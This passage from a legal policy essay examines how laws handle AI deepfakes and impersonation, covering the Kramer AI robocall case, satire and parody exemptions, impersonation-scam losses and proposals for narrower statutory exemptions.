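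The voters had an easier case. U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explains that a civil plaintiff needs to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, so the acquittal did not stop them. None of the three had been fooled, and all had voted, but they could still recover because the statutes set fixed damages of $500 under the federal robocall law and $2,000 under two state laws, tripled because Kramer had acted knowingly. Judge Steven McAuliffe accepted the recommendation, The Center Square reported.

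Most of the laws that worked against Kramer regulate how someone makes a call. They forbid artificial voices without the recipient's consent, false caller ID, and prerecorded political messages that do not identify their sponsor. A court does not have to decide whether the message was true or a joke, so these laws are much safer under the First Amendment than a ban on deceptive political speech. But no equivalent laws cover videos on social media.

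The civil ruling is a weaker precedent than it looks. Kramer never responded to the suit, so the court accepted the voters' allegations and heard no free speech defense. It also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under the part of the Voting Rights Act the voters relied on. The judge had earlier refused a preliminary injunction because the voters were not in danger of irreparable harm, according to the League of Women Voters, which brought the suit with them.

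Then Kramer refused to pay. "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts," he wrote in an email quoted in AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*. He had not paid the $6 million fine either, and the government normally has to file another lawsuit to collect one. The companies that carried the calls had more to lose, and two of them agreed to adopt a plan to prevent similar calls, in addition to Lingo's $1 million settlement.

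### Loophole or enforcement gap

Critics who regard the exemptions as a serious loophole have one clear real example. The Montana regulator dismissed three candidates' complaints about doctored mailers on the ground that the mailers were satire, though the candidates plainly thought voters might believe the pictures. Kramer's trial also shows how easily someone can claim a public-spirited purpose afterward. Under an exemption that depends on what the speaker meant, a judge or jury would have to take a story like his seriously.

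The evidence on scams suggests that weak enforcement is a bigger problem than exemptions. The federal ban on impersonating officials has no parody exemption, courts have upheld it, and a 2024 FTC rule makes it easier to recover money from people who impersonate governments or businesses. Yet reported losses to government impersonators rose from $789 million in 2024 to about $920 million in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025*. Losses might have grown faster without the ban. Reported fraud losses of all kinds reached $15.9 billion in 2025. The FTC told Congress that it had obtained more than $1.8 billion in redress for consumers, a sum not limited to impersonation cases.

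Campaign deepfakes fit neither account well. The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* calls it "debatable" whether the state laws have much force, and few regulators appear to have used them. Many midterm ads would have been lawful even without a satire exemption, because no rule applied to them. Where a state did have a rule, the constitutional problems that led courts to block laws in California, Hawaii and Montana discouraged enforcement. Narrowing the exemptions would have made those laws more vulnerable to constitutional challenge.

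The exemptions therefore seem to be a minor cause of harm overall, but a significant one for plausible fabrications about politicians, where the maker can point to a real political argument. The problems with reposted satire and text chatbots come from immunity rules and legal definitions. For scams, an exemption matters only in marginal cases, for instance if a platform hesitates to remove a fake endorsement because it contains the word "parody".

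### Narrower ways to write the exemptions

Congress or a state could keep scammers from using a parody label to claim an exemption by providing that no exemption applies to a replica used to collect money, investments or personal information. This would hardly restrict satirists if it required a working means of payment, since a comedian's mock commercial for an imaginary product would stay exempt. The main benefit would be speed, because the impersonated celebrity, or a platform handling a complaint, would no longer have to consider whether the advertisement was a joke.

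The current NO FAKES text is the best model for reposts, but it should also protect anyone who reposts a clip to discuss it. States cannot easily copy this approach while Section 230 protects users, so Congress has to make the change.

A documentary exemption could combine the federal and Tennessee versions. The maker would lose it only if viewers would take the clip for an authentic recording and the maker knew this or recklessly ignored it. This would protect an honest filmmaker who misjudged an audience, but not the person who added a fake date and film grain. A notice beside the synthetic scene would be good evidence of honesty, though the experiments on deepfake warnings suggest that it would not remove all of the clip's influence.

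A test of sincerity does not work for candidates, so they need a different rule. A legislature could borrow from *Masson* and let a candidate sue over a realistic video that attributes invented words to them, if the words materially misrepresent what the candidate has said and the maker knew that reasonable viewers would believe it. The claim would cover an invented monologue whether or not the maker meant it as criticism, but not the ad that showed Talarico reading his real posts. EPIC's brief supplies an argument that the claim is necessary: the public could check Xavier Alvarez's lie against a list of medal recipients, but no government could keep a record of everything a candidate has ever said. Courts would still be reluctant to order the video's removal before trial, so a candidate might win only after the election.

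EPIC also urged Judge Mendez to consider each of AB 2839's prohibitions separately, since the rules on candidates, officials and voting equipment could each stand alone. He struck them all down. Passing a narrow ban on deepfakes of election officials as a separate statute would make it easier for a court to uphold that ban, even if it struck down a broader rule on candidates.

Text impersonation is better left to impersonation laws like California's and Texas's than added to the definition of a digital replica. A right to control imitations of one's writing would threaten novels that contain invented letters, The Onion's made-up quotations, and parody accounts such as Anthony Novak's police page. The impersonation laws avoid most of this problem because they require a credible pretense and a harmful purpose. Legislatures could make clear that these laws apply to someone who sets up an automated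 system to impersonate others. They could also provide fixed damages, like those in the robocall case, so that a private person could afford to sue.

None of these changes would help identify an anonymous scammer abroad. Taiwan has tried to reach such people with a 2024 law that requires large online platforms to verify who is paying for an ad. Congress could adopt a similar rule for investment ads and withdraw Section 230 protection from platforms that ignore it. The rule would burden little protected speech, because someone soliciting investments has a weak claim to anonymity. A political satirist who pays to promote a video has a much stronger claim under *McIntyre*, the decision on anonymous campaign leaflets, so the rule should not cover every ad that shows a public figure. Scammers would also turn to stolen accounts and shell companies, which would make verification less effective,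 but they would have to spend more to evade it.
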